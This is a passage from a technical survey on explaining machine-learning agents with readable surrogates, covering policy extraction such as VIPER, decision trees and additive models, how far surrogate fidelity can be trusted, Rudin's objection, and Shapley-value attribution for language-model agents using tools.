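| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN produced more accurate trees than C4.5 on all four tasks, although the difference was not statistically significant for DNA promoters. TREPAN's trees averaged 9 to 12 internal nodes, while C4.5's tree for protein-coding DNA averaged 155. These results come from an early period of neural network research, and the networks had a single layer of at most 40 units. Craven and Shavlik judged readability by counting nodes and symbols and did not test whether people understood the trees.

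### VIPER and agents that act repeatedly

An agent that acts many times in a row is harder to copy, because each action affects the situations that follow. Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and produces a policy, which assigns an action to each state. Suppose a decision tree learns to play the video game Pong only from games that a neural network played. After one small mistake, the tree's paddle may be in a position that never occurred in those games, so the tree has no examples of how to recover.

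Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Let the network play and record each state with the network's action.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the earlier ones and draw a new training sample that favours states where a wrong action is costly.
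5. Train a new tree on this sample, repeat the process many times and keep the best tree.

An earlier algorithm, DAgger, already collected the states that the student model reaches. VIPER added the weighting by cost. The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards if the network plays as usual. Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. The weight of a state is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions. If the ball is far away, the expected total might be 10 points, or 9.5 after the worst move, so the weight is 0.5. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move might reduce the expected total from 10 to 2, so the weight is 8. VIPER would then sample the second state 16 times as often. A tree with a limited number of splits will therefore use more of them on moments that decide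 the game.

On Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that got the maximum score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Both trees received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, not the image on the screen. For the cart-pole task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, three nodes were enough. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and got a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

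Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove things about them. For a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. A solver then found that the tree could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle might swing back and forth and miss it. After they added one node to correct this, the solver proved that the tree never loses. The neural network didn't have this flaw, so the copying introduced it. Proofs about a tree don't apply to the network it copies, so Farooq and Iqbal also simulated their original drone networks. The measured safety rates were within 0.6 percentage points of those calculated from the trees.

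### Newer ways to copy an agent

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to copy neural networks. Training a small policy on states it reached itself worked better than training it on the network's runs, both on simple control tasks and on simulated robots. None of the small policies could solve the game Seaquest, where each state has 180 numbers.

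*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with a tree of up to 1,024 leaves and cuts it back. The method counts how often the agent uses each node, removes the least-used ones and runs the agent again. If the reward falls too far, it restores the nodes and tries removing fewer, because a rarely used node may prevent a crash. On a lunar landing task, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned about 90 percent of the network's reward, and one with 32 leaves earned 78 percent. However, rewards varied widely between runs, and some trees with about 120 leaves did worse than the one with 32. On half-cheetah, even the unpruned tree earned 5,023, compared with 8,898 for the network.

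Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, copied the decisions of a language model, GPT-6 Luna. When a simulated warehouse robot gets stuck, the language model decides whether the robot should plan a new route, wait or call a person. The software turns these answers into a tree with 13 features, such as how long the robot has stood still and whether the obstacle is moving. A rule takes effect once the language model has confirmed it in two separate runs, and a conflicting answer splits it into narrower rules. After 200 training layouts, the trees handled 18 or 19 of 20 new layouts correctly without the language model. The language model handled 15 to 18 correctly when it made every decision itself.

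The robot's tree doesn't copy the language model exactly, because the software removes rules that don't help. After each run, it checks whether each intervention was needed by replaying the simulation without it. In all three training runs, the language model taught the tree to wait whenever a moving pedestrian was ahead. The robot nearly always got going again afterwards, so waiting seemed to work. The software dropped the rule once the wait had proved unnecessary or harmful in ten replays. This improved the robot but made the tree a less accurate record of the language model. In a separate experiment with repeated layouts, the language model tended to give the same answer again after the software had dropped a rule.

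A tree can therefore be a good replacement for an agent without being a good explanation of it. Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree kept the power grid running for an average of 4,728 steps, compared with 3,884 for the neural network it copied. But the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected, while the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded. *SPOT* (2025) proposes optimising a tree directly for reward instead of copying a network. Such a tree may be a good readable agent, but it doesn't explain any other agent.

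### Trees, rule lists and additive models

A **decision tree** makes it easy to trace one decision, even when the whole tree is too large to understand. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees have about 1,800 internal nodes each, but no decision requires more than 15 tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER because people can't work through a deep tree themselves, even though software can always list the tests behind an action.

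A **rule list** is a series of if-then rules with a default at the end. The worked tree reduces to a one-rule list: decline if the applicant has three or more missed payments and a loan-to-income ratio above 0.4, otherwise approve. Longer lists are harder to read than they look, because the tenth rule applies only to cases that the first nine didn't catch. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) uses stand-alone rules instead. Each one includes all its conditions, so a reader can check or edit it without rereading the others. But two stand-alone rules can give opposite answers for the same applicant, so the analyst has to decide which one takes precedence.

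An **additive model** gives each feature its own contribution and adds them up:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value and each f turns one feature into points. A credit scorecard is a simple additive model. Additive models work well when a decision depends on many small factors. Suppose the agent declines anyone with at least five of ten minor warning signs. A scorecard can express this with one point per sign and a cut-off of five, while a tree that tests one sign at a time needs 462 leaves. But in an additive model, a feature's contribution can't depend on the other features. If the agent treats a long loan term as a risk for older applicants and an advantage for younger ones, the model will average the two effects and may show almost no effect.

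*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches by fitting a small linear model in each leaf of a tree. For example, the tree could separate older from younger applicants, and each leaf could have its own formula for the loan term. The paper compares four tree-building algorithms on how well the trees match the original model, how many leaves they have, and whether slightly different training data lead to the same groups.

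No type of model is best for every agent. In Kohler and colleagues' tests, a tree gave the best balance of reward and simplicity on Pong, while a small neural network was best on a lunar landing task. They measured simplicity by the length of the program and the time it needed to compute an action, without asking people to judge it. For a loan agent, an analyst could fit a tree and an additive model of similar length and see which one reproduces more of the agent's decisions on new applications.

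All three types describe single decisions. When the order of an agent's actions matters, a diagram of states and the transitions between them may work better. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel and Bartocci, 2026) derives such diagrams from the records of a language-model agent that tests computer systems for security flaws. The diagrams can show where the agent gets stuck in a loop.

### Turning text into features

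A decision tree needs a table of features, but a language-model agent reads text. The simplest solution is to make each feature the presence of a single word, such as whether the file contains "overdue". This usually works poorly because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. "No overdue payments" and "two overdue payments" would get the same value for that feature.

Gao and colleagues compared rules that combine words into a decision with rules that combine variables extracted from inside the language model. Their method, J-Miner, obtains these variables by translating internal vectors into words from the model's vocabulary, which needn't occur in the text. In one negative text, for example, "worse" was active although the word didn't appear. On five classification tasks, rules based on words matched 61.4 percent of the model's decisions with one word and 74.6 percent with 32.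 Rules based on internal variables matched 80.4 percent with one variable and 91.6 percent with 16.

However, the names of these variables are only labels. "Worse" means that the method detected a certain internal signal, not that the text describes something as worse. The method also requires access to the model's internal vectors, which providers of closed models generally don't offer. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a small separate model to predict the variables from the text alone. It matched 93.3 percent of the original decisions when its training also included those decisions, and 91.1 percent when it didn't. But the improvement came from predictions that pushed the rule towards the original decision, not from more accurate values for the variables, so the rule's stated reasons became no more accurate.

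Other methods use features closer to ordinary language. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) uses typical sentences as features. *LAMP* (2025) builds local linear surrogates from the factors named in a language model's own explanations. These factors are readable, but the surrogate can miss an influence that the explanations leave out.

People who know the task can also design the features. Farooq and Iqbal's trees matched 78.2 percent of the drones' actions with raw sensor readings, and 97.9 percent with features such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours in range. For the loan agent, an analyst might extract income, missed payments, time in the current job and type of contract from each file, by hand or with a second language model. Any reading errors the second model made would become errors in the surrogate.

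The surrogate can use only information that has been turned into features. Suppose the agent declines applicants whose employer's letter sounds lukewarm. If the table has no column for the letter's tone, the tree may use a short time in the job instead, because new employees tend to get less enthusiastic letters. The tree could then reproduce most of the decisions but give the wrong reason for them. Dividing values into ranges also loses information. If a column records only "three or more" missed payments, the tree can't show that the agent treats three differently from six.

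The source of the table's values also matters. A surrogate can reveal that the agent misread the debt burden only if the table contains the correct figure. If the analyst builds the table from the agent's own records, the case will look like an ordinary decline for high debt. For each applicant, she could record both the agent's figure and the one in the original documents, and first examine the applications where they differ.

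## How far a surrogate can be trusted

The three-rule tree fitted to the loan agent gives the same answer as the agent on 9,600 of the 10,000 recorded decisions, a fidelity of 96 percent. This is only two percentage points better than a surrogate that always answers "approve", which would score 94 percent because the agent declined only 600 applicants.

### Scoring the loan tree

| | Agent declined | Agent approved | Total |
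|---|---|---|---|
| Tree declines | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Tree approves | 250 | 9,250 | 9,500 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The tree declines 350 of the 600 applicants the agent declined (58 percent) and approves the other 250 (42 percent). It declines 500 applicants in all, so 70 percent of its declines match the agent's.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If the tree and the agent declined 5 and 6 percent of applicants respectively, at random, they would agree on 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.6 percent of cases. Kappa divides the agreement above this level by the maximum possible agreement above it. The tree and the agent agree on 96 percent of cases, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.62. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a kappa of at least 0.8, along with three other criteria, to count a simple rule as a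 faithful surrogate. The loan tree falls well below this cut-off, although the cut-off is a convention.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) recommends checking whether a surrogate improves on a named reference predictor. A predictor that always approves makes 600 errors and the surrogate tree makes 400, a third fewer. The tree's errors are unevenly spread. It matches the agent 98.3 percent of the time in the leaf for applicants with fewer than three missed payments, but only 70 percent of the time in each of the other two leaves, so the overall figure of 96 percent describes neither group well.

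A less useful tree can have higher overall fidelity. Without its second split, the tree would decline everyone with three or more missed payments. Its fidelity would fall to 94.8 percent, but it would catch 440 of the 600 declines instead of 350. *DeforestVis* (2023) warns that overall agreement can be a poor measure when one outcome is rare or some mistakes cause more harm than others. An analyst should therefore report fidelity for each outcome and each leaf, alongside the score of a trivial baseline. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) also found that fidelity differed between groups of people, and recommends checking each group separately.

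### The ceiling set by randomness

Some agents give different answers to the same input, which limits the fidelity any surrogate can reach. Suppose an agent with two possible answers gives its usual one 95 percent of the time on every input. A fixed surrogate does best by always predicting the usual answer, so on average it can match at most 95 percent of single runs. Two runs of the agent agree only 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), because either run can produce the unusual answer.

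In practice, an analyst measures how often two runs agree and has to infer the ceiling from that rate, but the ceiling also depends on how the randomness is spread across inputs. Suppose a different agent is fully consistent on 81 percent of inputs and tosses a coin on the other 19 percent. Two of its runs also agree 90.5 percent of the time, but here the ceiling is 90.5 percent too, since a surrogate can match a coin toss only half the time.

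Real systems may be closer to the coin-tossing agent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports running Jev, a model that returns a verdict with a probability, five times on a set of grading questions. About 3 percent of the verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

Randomness varies a lot between systems. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that four of five models of this kind made the same choice on all 50 repeated questions, and the fifth did so on 96 percent. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that agreement across three runs ranged from 92.3 to 100 percent for 13 such models. More open-ended tasks can be much less repeatable. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a language model extracted the legal issues from court judgments,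 and two of its runs agreed less with each other (F1 of 78.3 percent) than two human experts did (88.1 percent).

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models. They ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it, and scored consistency as

average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in 95 percent of runs on every task scores 0.81, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The formula counts two failed runs as consistent even if the agent did different things in each, so a surrogate that predicts actions may face a lower ceiling than these scores imply.

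Running the agent several times per input and keeping the most common decision raises the maximum fidelity a surrogate can reach. With three runs in the 95 percent example, the most common decision matches the agent's usual one 99.3 percent of the time. But the surrogate then describes what the agent usually does, which is little help to an applicant who got an unusual decision.

### Different trees for the same system

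A high-fidelity surrogate can still mislead readers about what the system uses, partly because quite different decision trees can imitate the same system about equally well.

In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) trained a random forest, kept it fixed, and fitted small trees to its decisions 100 times, each time on 1,000 new synthetic cases. They counted two trees as the same if they used the same features at the same splits, even if the cut-offs differed. The most common tree appeared in 44 percent of runs on mammography data and 11 percent on breast cancer data. Some of the breast cancer trees split first on the radius of the cell nuclei and others on the perimeter, which carries nearly the same information. Doctors shown different trees could come away with different ideas of what mattered most.

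Zhou and colleagues' solution is to keep adding cases until a new sample is unlikely to change which tree wins. For two competing trees, the number needed is about

n = 2z²σ² / d²

where d is the average difference between their errors, σ² is the variance of that difference from case to case, and z is 1.645 for a 5 percent risk. Suppose two loan trees disagree about 4 percent of applicants, and one of them matches the agent 0.5 percentage points more often. Telling them apart takes about 8,700 applications. If the gap is 0.1 points, it takes about 216,000.

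With up to 100,000 cases per run, the most common tree appeared in 94 percent of runs on the breast cancer data and in every run on the mammography data. The method no longer seemed to help on the breast cancer data when the trees had seven levels instead of three. Even when the method produces the same tree every time, it may choose that tree by only a tiny margin over one that explains the system differently.

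*Approximation Trees* (2018) points out that this instability matters only if the tree is meant to explain another system, not if the lender uses the tree itself to make decisions.

### A proxy for a protected attribute

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a regression to scores from Broward County, Florida, found a large coefficient for race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

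Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that the regression wrongly assumed that the score changes with age in a straight line. They estimate that the score falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33 and by only 0.021 points a year after 50. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so the race coefficient could have picked up part of the age effect that the straight line missed. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the score and predicted the remainder. Their best model had a typical error of 0.506 with race as an input and 0.520 without it.

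This doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race. All four types of model tested did slightly better with race as an input. The researchers' age curve is a conjecture that only the vendor could confirm. They also had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, which may be related to race.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) examines a class of models that imitate the COMPAS score for violent crime almost equally well. It measures how much each model's error grows after shuffling race and sex among the defendants. For some models the error didn't grow at all, while for the most dependent ones it could grow by up to 56 percent. The data are therefore consistent with either no reliance on race and sex or a modest amount, but an analyst who fitted a single surrogate would have seen only one of these answers.

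A surrogate can also hide a proxy that the system responds to. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested language models on complaints rewritten in styles associated with different ages, education levels and social status. The average differences between groups were very small, but GPT-5-mini had a 6.3 percent chance of making different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint. A surrogate that uses only the facts of the complaint must give both versions the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them whenever the model's decisions differ. Its overall fidelity could still be nearly 97 percent, and its rules would not include writing style.

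### Inputs outside the sampled range

Fidelity depends on the inputs as well as on the surrogate. In the loan example, 8 percent of applicants have three or more missed payments. If that share rose to 30 percent in a recession, and fidelity within each leaf stayed the same, the tree's overall fidelity would fall from 96 to 90 percent without any change to the agent or the tree.

A surrogate's fidelity can drop further on inputs unlike any in the sample. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network on California housing data from only the middle 80 percent of the income range and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate reproduced about 65 percent of the variation in the network's outputs within that range and in the richest tenth, but only 29 percent in the poorest tenth. Part of the drop may come from the measure, which gives a lower score for the same error if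 the network's outputs vary less within a group. Still, an analyst who tested only the middle and richest groups would have missed the drop.

Simplified versions of transformers show the same problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified the vectors that determine attention. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's nearly 100 percent of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Another simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so a developer relying on it would have overestimated the real model.

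A decision tree does not indicate when an input is unusual. It sends an applicant with 15 missed payments to the same leaf as one with three, even if nobody in the sample had more than six. *Context-Adaptive Inference* advises flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. For the loan tree, the analyst could print the number of cases and the range of values next to each leaf.

### Rudin's objection

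Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a surrogate good enough to trust should replace the system it explains, because nobody would need the system if the surrogate matched it completely. If the surrogate matches 90 percent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a reader can't tell which ones. It may also use different features from the system, so Rudin prefers to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. When something goes wrong, the developer has to troubleshoot both the system and the surrogate.

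The argument is persuasive only if readable models perform about as well as opaque ones. Rudin says they usually do when the data consist of meaningful features, as in a table of loan records. Her main example is again COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs. A list of three rules using only age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. She writes that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

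Her point about perfect surrogates needs qualifying, because a born-again tree is a perfect surrogate for a collection of trees but may be too large to read. Vidal and Ferry add that no known method can always check quickly whether a given tree is equivalent to the collection.

An imperfect surrogate may also be a poor replacement for the original model. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a linear surrogate reproduced 92 percent of the variation in a network's predictions of medical costs. It explained 67 percent of the variation in the actual costs, compared with 78 percent for a linear model trained directly on the costs and 87 percent for the network. A lender convinced by Rudin should therefore train a new readable model on repayments instead of using the surrogate to make decisions.

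Rudin's point about imperfect surrogates is too strong when the analyst knows which explanations are doubtful. A reader of the loan tree can see that one leaf is right 98.3 percent of the time, while the leaf that explains declines is right only 70 percent of the time. However, 70 percent is not good enough for a letter giving the reasons for a decline.

A surrogate can also replace the agent for only some decisions. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models, in which a readable part decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest on. The lender could automatically approve the 9,200 applicants with fewer than three missed payments and leave the other 800 to the agent. The rule would then be the actual reason for 92 percent of decisions. It would also approve 160 people whom the agent declined, and the lender would have to find out whether they repay.

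### Systems bought from vendors

A surrogate may be the best option for someone who can't open or replace a system, such as a defendant or a journalist. This is a weaker justification for the court or lender that chose the product. Rudin argues that vendors profit from secrecy while other people suffer the consequences of mistakes. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally good readable model exists or, as a milder measure, requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are.

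Outsiders also tend to have the worst data for building a surrogate. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes an audit for people who can't run the system. The auditor trains one readable model to imitate the vendor's scores and another to predict the real outcomes, then looks at where the two differ. The paper's statistical test indicated that the ProPublica data probably lack at least one important input to COMPAS. Any surrogate built from those data would have to make up for the missing input with other features. A lender negotiating a contract can avoid much of this problem by insisting on the list of inputs and the right to run test cases.

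### Agents with no simple equivalent

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data, and a three-rule list cannot process an employer's letter. For tasks like this, replacing the language model with an interpretable model is not yet realistic. But the lender could separate reading the file from deciding on the loan, using the language model to extract income, debts and missed payments, then applying a published scorecard to them. Rudin's objection still applies to the decision, and the extracted figures can be checked against the documents.

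Some researchers study an open language model as a stand-in for a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that two models can make matching predictions even when their attributions differ.

### Audits that look for regions of concern

An auditor doesn't need every rule of a surrogate to be right, because she can test a suspicious rule on the system itself. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tried this with models that predict stroke outcomes. They planted one flaw, such as underestimating risk for a subgroup of patients, in each of 24 models and mixed in eight models without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and could see only the model's predictions.

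GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written by Liu and Yang, who knew what kinds of flaw to look for, found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates reproduced 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' outputs on average. They were useful for searching, but they typically had 128 terms, far too many for a person to take in.

The audits also produced many false leads. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 percent failed the check. Most of the failed reports described effects that were present in the model but too small to count, but 15 percent of all 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model at all. This error rate is tolerable in an audit, where checking a report takes a few more queries, but it would be unacceptable in letters to patients or borrowers.

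Of the three replies, this one fits best with Rudin's own view, since an auditor can treat the surrogate as a summary of predictions. The tree gets 400 of the loan agent's decisions wrong, and 240 of those concern the 800 applicants with three or more missed payments. An auditor with time to read only a few hundred files should start with those 240. She should also sample the 160 applicants whom the agent declined despite fewer missed payments, because the tree doesn't explain those decisions.

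## Explaining language-model agents that use tools over many steps

Since 2025, researchers have applied Shapley values to language-model agents by treating documents, tools, instructions or individual steps as the players. The formula is the same, but researchers mostly no longer have to invent values for absent inputs, because a language model can run without a document or a tool.

Computing Shapley values for a language-model agent raises two new difficulties. The agent outputs text, so the analyst needs a rule that turns text into a number. The output also varies from run to run, while Shapley's proof requires each coalition to have one fixed value.

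### What randomness does to the axioms

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which Shapley guarantees survive when a language model's answers vary. Suppose an analyst wants to divide the loan agent's answer between two documents, the bank statements and the employer's letter. She scores each answer from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the one the agent gave with both documents. These scores are invented:

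| Documents present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| statements | 0.60 |
| letter | 0.30 |
| both | 1.00 |

The statements' value is the average of 0.40 and 0.70, which is 0.55. The letter's value is the average of 0.10 and 0.40, which is 0.25. The total is 0.80, as efficiency requires. But the calculation uses the score for the statements alone twice, once to find the statements' gain and once as the starting point for the letter's gain. If the software runs the agent again for the second use and gets 0.50 instead of 0.60, the letter's value rises to 0.30 and the total to 0.85.

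Caching solves this by storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it. It also reduces the calculation for ten inputs from 10,240 runs to 1,024. Naudot and colleagues warn that cached results can make the model look less random than it is. In the example, the stored value could just as well have been 0.50.

Averaging several runs per coalition reduces the noise but doesn't restore the efficiency property on its own, because two averages of the same coalition will still differ a little. Storing each average and reusing it whenever that coalition recurs reduces the noise and restores efficiency, but it takes several times as many runs.

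Naudot and colleagues prove that symmetry and the null player axiom hold even without caching. However, the null player axiom applies only if the measured scores are exactly the same with and without the input, which almost never happens when the wording varies. An irrelevant document will therefore usually get a small attribution, and the analyst needs repeated runs to distinguish that attribution from a real one.

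A sliding-window variant needs fewer model runs because it tests only coalitions within a small group of neighbouring inputs and keeps everything else in the prompt. With ten inputs and a window of three, this takes 64 runs. However, it violates efficiency and symmetry. Suppose the agent declines only if the prompt contains both the first and the third of three documents. A window of two never removes both at once, so the first and third documents each get full credit for the decision, and the total is twice what it should be.

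In a test where GPT-4.1 mini had to name a disease from 4 to 10 symptoms, the cached values tracked the uncached ones most consistently, and values from removing one symptom at a time did so least consistently. The uncached values are also random, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is most accurate.

TokenSHAP, a 2024 method, treats individual tokens as players and samples coalitions at random. Naudot and colleagues criticise it as unstable. For a loan file, whole documents or paragraphs are more practical players.

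### Tools as players

Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, applies the same idea to an agent's tools. The method works as follows:

1. Run the agent on a request with all its tools and keep the answer.
2. Run it again without each tool in turn, then with randomly chosen subsets of the tools.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure its cosine similarity to the original answer. This similarity is the value of the subset.
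4. Calculate each tool's Shapley value from these similarities.

Horovicz tested AgentSHAP with GPT-4o-mini and eight tools from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools such as a calculator, a stock price lookup and a Wikipedia search.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Three repeated runs, 9 requests, 3 tools | Average similarity of 0.945 between the sets of scores |
| Removing the highest-scoring tool | Similarity to the original answer fell by 0.67 |
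| Removing the lowest-scoring tool | Similarity fell by 0.05 |
| Adding four unrelated tools | Expected tool averaged 0.53, unrelated tools 0.07 |

The expected tool ranked first for all requests in the repeated runs and for six of seven after the unrelated tools were added.

The figure of 0.945 is the cosine similarity of the tools' scores across runs, not of the agent's answers. When one tool dominates, this similarity can stay high even if the scores change considerably. For one arithmetic request, the calculator's score varied between 0.74 and 0.98. If the other two tools had each scored 0.13 when the calculator scored 0.74, and 0.01 when it scored 0.98, the similarity would still be 0.97.

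The removal test is partly circular because AgentSHAP calculates its scores from how much the answer changes when tools are missing, and the test measures the same kind of change when one tool is removed. The gap between 0.67 and 0.05 shows that the calculation is consistent with itself. Testing whether the answers became less correct would be more informative.

Similarity to the original answer doesn't measure correctness. If a faulty credit database causes the loan agent to decline a reliable applicant, removing the database changes the answer, so the database gets a high score for causing a mistake. The measure may also miss a change in the decision, because two letters that differ only in "approve" and "decline" share nearly all their words, and their embeddings may be close. For a loan agent, a better value function would be the share of runs in which it declines.

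Even the arithmetic result is hard to interpret. The agent was asked to calculate (5 + 6) × 3, which GPT-4o-mini can presumably do without a calculator, so the tool's high score may come from a change in the answer's wording. Horovicz doesn't report how similar two answers are when the agent has the same tools both times, so readers can't tell how much of the change is normal variation.

AgentSHAP also ignores the order of calls, as Horovicz acknowledges. An agent that looks up a credit record before reading the file may reach a different decision than if it had looked it up afterwards, but both runs involve the same set of tools. And if the agent calls one tool five times and only the third call goes wrong, the tool still gets a single score.

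The number of runs grows quickly with the number of tools because the method samples a fixed share of all subsets. Horovicz sampled half, which takes about 130 runs for eight tools and about 524,000 for 20. A developer can avoid this growth by fixing the number of runs instead. For example, permutation sampling with 50 orders of 20 tools takes about 1,050 runs, though with more sampling error.

### Instructions as players

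Two studies from August 2026 check whether the agent completed its task instead of measuring similarity. Both divide a skill (a file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of work) into parts and estimate how much each part contributes to the agent's success rate. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four skills with GPT-5.5. One skill raised the success rate on spreadsheet tasks from about 28 to 78 percent.

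Instructions depend on each other in ways that features in a table don't. If one line tells the agent to run a script and a coalition leaves out the script, the agent may fail because the instructions are broken. Li and colleagues therefore allow only coalitions in which every part has the parts it needs. They also calculate each value twice, once after deleting the missing parts and once after replacing them with neutral text of the same length. Comparing the two values reveals parts that are useful but so long that they get in the way, which should be shortened rather than removed.

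Their results also confirm the weakness of removing one part at a time. In the spreadsheet skill, removing either of two redundant instructions hardly affected the score, while removing both clearly lowered it. The skill's Shapley values added up to 0.479, close to the measured improvement of 0.500, whereas the effects of removing parts one at a time added up to −0.500.

This accuracy requires many runs of the agent. For a skill with 50 parts, a straightforward calculation with ten orderings of the parts and 40 tasks takes 40,800 runs. Li and colleagues reduced this more than tenfold by using a small group of tasks for each ordering and stopping once the score was close to that of the full skill.

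In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated exact values for three skills with 9 to 11 parts, which required between 512 and 2,048 versions of each skill. They tested each version on only three tasks, so its score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. They warn that in a tightly linked procedure, a step can get a high value because everything after it fails without it. A loan agent's tool for opening PDF files would get a very high value for the same reason, but that wouldn't explain why the agent declined someone.

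Both studies measure how much instructions help on average over a set of tasks. Their results help a developer edit the instructions but don't explain any single run.

### SHAP on a summary of the run

Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and applies SHAP to a description of its behaviour. Chaduvula and colleagues used 50 runs on the airline tasks of TAU-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers change or cancel bookings. They gave GPT-5 the record of each run, but not its outcome, and had it label whether the agent had broken each of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools and keeping track of the booking's current state. They then trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six yes-or-no labels and calculated its SHAP values.

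| Rule | Broken in failed runs | Broken in successful runs | Average size of SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the customer's intent | 63.2% | 41.9% | 0.473 |
| Tracking the state | 52.6% | 19.4% | 0.422 |
| Calling tools correctly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.415 |
| Choosing the right tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.122 |
| Noticing and fixing errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 0.115 |
| Keeping to the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 0.090 |

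The paper's percentages for state tracking correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but its table of runs lists 22 failures and 28 successes. If three failures were mistakenly counted as successes, the corrected rates would be between 45 and 59 percent for failed runs and between 11 and 21 percent for successful ones, so the pattern would remain. The sample is small, though. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the original difference, which is weak evidence when a study compares six rules.

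These SHAP values explain the logistic regression, not the agent. The third row of the table shows that incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents that attempt more also make more small, fixable mistakes. A developer who took the SHAP ranking as a list of causes might spend weeks on tool calls without preventing any failures. The paper's abstract uses causal language, stating that inconsistent state tracking "reduces success probability by 49%". Of the runs with this fault, 37.5 percent succeeded, compared with 73.5 percent of those without it, but difficult bookings could cause both the faults and the failures.

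The SHAP values also don't show when in a run a fault occurred. Each run enters the regression as six labels with no information about time, so losing track at step 3 is recorded the same way as losing track at step 30. In a linear model, every run with a given label also gets the same SHAP value for it. If the background consists of all 50 runs, the average of 0.422 implies a value of about −0.66 for each run with a state-tracking fault and +0.31 for every other run. Someone investigating one failed booking would learn only that the judge found a fault and that runs with such faults usually fail.

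Chaduvula and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They recommend SHAP only for summarising many runs, and prefer the judge's reading of the record for finding out what went wrong in one run. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses SHAP to summarise many runs, applying TreeSHAP to a model that predicts success from 12 features such as the number of steps.

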